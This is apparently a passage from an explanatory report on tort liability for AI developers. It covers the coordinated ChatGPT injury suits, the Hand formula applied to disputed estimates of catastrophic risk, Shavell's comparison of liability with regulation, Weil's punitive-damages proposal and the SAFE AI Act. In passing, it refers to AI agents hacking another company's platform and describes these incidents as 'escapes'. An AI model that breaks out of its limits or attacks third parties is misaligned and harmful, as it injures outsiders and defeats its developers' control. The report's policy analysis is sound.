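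California has coordinated its ChatGPT product liability cases before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 in June 2026, and there were 33 by the start of December. Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the coordinated cases had produced a verdict by early December. An earlier suit against the companion service Character.AI survived a motion to dismiss, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before it reached a jury.

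Suits about violence against other people also raise the question of what the developer could have foreseen. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

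The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". A verdict on that question could affect how quickly developers release models, but it would provide very little information about whether a future model might kill millions of people.

### The Hand formula and a disputed probability

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. He wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Since most precautions only reduce a risk, economists usually compare a precaution's burden with how much it reduces expected harm.

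Suppose a chatbot safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents one death a year. With a life valued at $9.1 million, as in the earlier example, a careful developer would adopt it. Jurors could be wrong about the number of deaths prevented by a third and still get the right answer.

Estimates of catastrophic risk differ by far more than a third. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.38%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the danger below 0.01%. The highest of these estimates is hundreds of times the lowest, though they do not all describe the same event.

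The table gives the expected harm prevented by a hypothetical safeguard that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, again valuing each life at $9.1 million.

| Chance of catastrophe without the safeguard | Harm prevented if a million people would die | Harm prevented if all eight billion people would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9.1 billion | $73 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $91 million | $730 billion |
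| 1 in 1,000,000 | $910,000 | $7.3 billion |

For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 900, so the verdict depends on which expert the jurors believe. For extinction, the formula requires the safeguard in every row. Few people would follow the arithmetic that far, because it would justify almost any expense against almost any imaginable disaster. A developer could also use it to claim that a tiny chance of its model preventing a deadly pandemic outweighs the danger.

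Jurors also have to decide how to handle their own uncertainty. A juror might hear one expert put the chance of the million-death catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, and think the second is 60% likely to be right. If she adopts the estimate she thinks more likely, the developer was not negligent. If she averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right, the chance is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250, and the developer should have bought the safeguard.

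Averaging fits negligence law better, because the test is what a careful developer would have done before anyone knew which expert was right. Such a developer would not ignore a 40% chance that the danger was serious. But the civil standard of "more likely than not" could easily lead jurors to pick one expert. California's standard jury instructions do not mention the formula and tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would do. Jurors who knew that the catastrophe had happened would probably overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand, as people did in the hindsight experiments.

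### Shavell on liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways for a society to control risks: lawsuits and rules set in advance. He compared them on four points to explain when a society should rely on each.

| Consideration | Which it favours | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
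| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if companies know more than regulators | Developers know their own models best, but a regulator could compare several developers |
| Whether the company can pay for the harm | Regulation, if the harm could exceed its assets | A catastrophe could bankrupt any developer |
| Whether the company will face a suit | Regulation, if victims cannot trace the harm or many years pass | Chat logs make some injuries traceable; an anonymous attacker's use of a model may not be |
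| Administrative costs | Liability, since courts act only when harm occurs | Few suits now, but very expensive ones |

The second point matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $9.1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $9.1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on removing the danger, although the public would gain about nine times that amount. Anthropic's warning about insurance is evidence that this gap is real, since victims bear any loss that a company can neither pay nor insure against.

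Shavell concluded that society often needs both regulation and liability. Regulators can set minimum standards, while the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to deal with dangers regulators have missed. For the same reason, he thought a company's compliance with regulations should not automatically protect it from liability.

### Whether damages could prevent a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lawsuits could do more than Shavell's second point suggests. He proposed treating the training and deployment of the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that developers would pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. He also proposed requiring them to carry liability insurance.

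His most original proposal concerns catastrophes so large that no court could collect damages afterwards. To give developers a reason to prevent them now, he would add punitive damages to smaller cases in which the developer had run the same kind of risk. Suppose the company whose platform OpenAI's agents hacked lost $1 million. If one such escape in 100,000 led to a $9.1 trillion catastrophe, the developer should pay another $91 million, because 100,000 such payments would equal the cost of the catastrophe.

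The calculation again depends on a probability that experts disagree about. If only one escape in ten million were catastrophic, the extra payment would be $910,000 rather than $91 million. Mock jurors misapplied a simpler punitive-damages formula in Viscusi's experiments. Such large awards may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be lawful, and $91 million would be 91 times the $1 million compensation. Weil's supporters can reply that the Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, and that legislators could authorise such awards, but neither argument is certain to win.

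Other critics doubt that juries would be consistent enough to guide developers. In the Roundup cases, juries awarded anywhere from nothing to more than $2 billion on much the same science. Advocates of liability can reply that deterrence depends on the average payment, so a company facing hundreds of suits may still have roughly the right incentive. That argument works for chatbot injuries if awards that are too high offset those that are too low, but it works badly for rare and enormous claims, where a developer may face only one verdict.

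Courts may also act too late. Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argued in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law should regulate AI systems themselves, because piecemeal rules and lawsuits over particular uses would miss the largest dangers. Weil's supporters can point out that the threat of liability influences companies before any harm occurs, and that Congress has been slow to pass rules. Their case is strongest if small accidents come before large ones, as the hacking incidents of 2026 might suggest, because nobody could sue if the first serious failure killed everyone.

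AI developers already face some liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded in a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, that developers who do not follow the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability under existing law. But the details of that law vary by state, and courts have tested few of them.

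### Safe harbours and the SAFE AI Act

A safe harbour would make liability more predictable by protecting developers who meet a set standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from suits over what customers do with their models. California's failed SB 813 took a similar approach. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would have protected developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published information about their models.

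Under such a scheme, specialists would judge safety in advance, instead of jurors who had just heard about a tragedy. Developers would also have less reason to fear that jurors would punish them for analysing risks, as Viscusi's mock jurors did. But the standard could be wrong or out of date, or certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, and complete immunity would then remove the main way of discovering the problem. Shavell's argument supports weaker protection, such as letting a certified developer avoid punitive damages while still paying for the harm it causes, or telling jurors to presume that it took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

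The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would move the other way. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, combining liability with regulation much as Shavell recommended.

If this liability does not depend on fault, jurors in a hacking case would need to decide only whether the model caused damage its developer did not intend, and how much that damage cost. They would not need the Hand formula or a forecast of catastrophe. Lawyers would still argue over what "unintended" means when a user gives an agent a vague instruction. The clause might not help the Raines, because Adam was a user of ChatGPT and not a third party. A developer that caused a catastrophe would still owe far more than it could pay.
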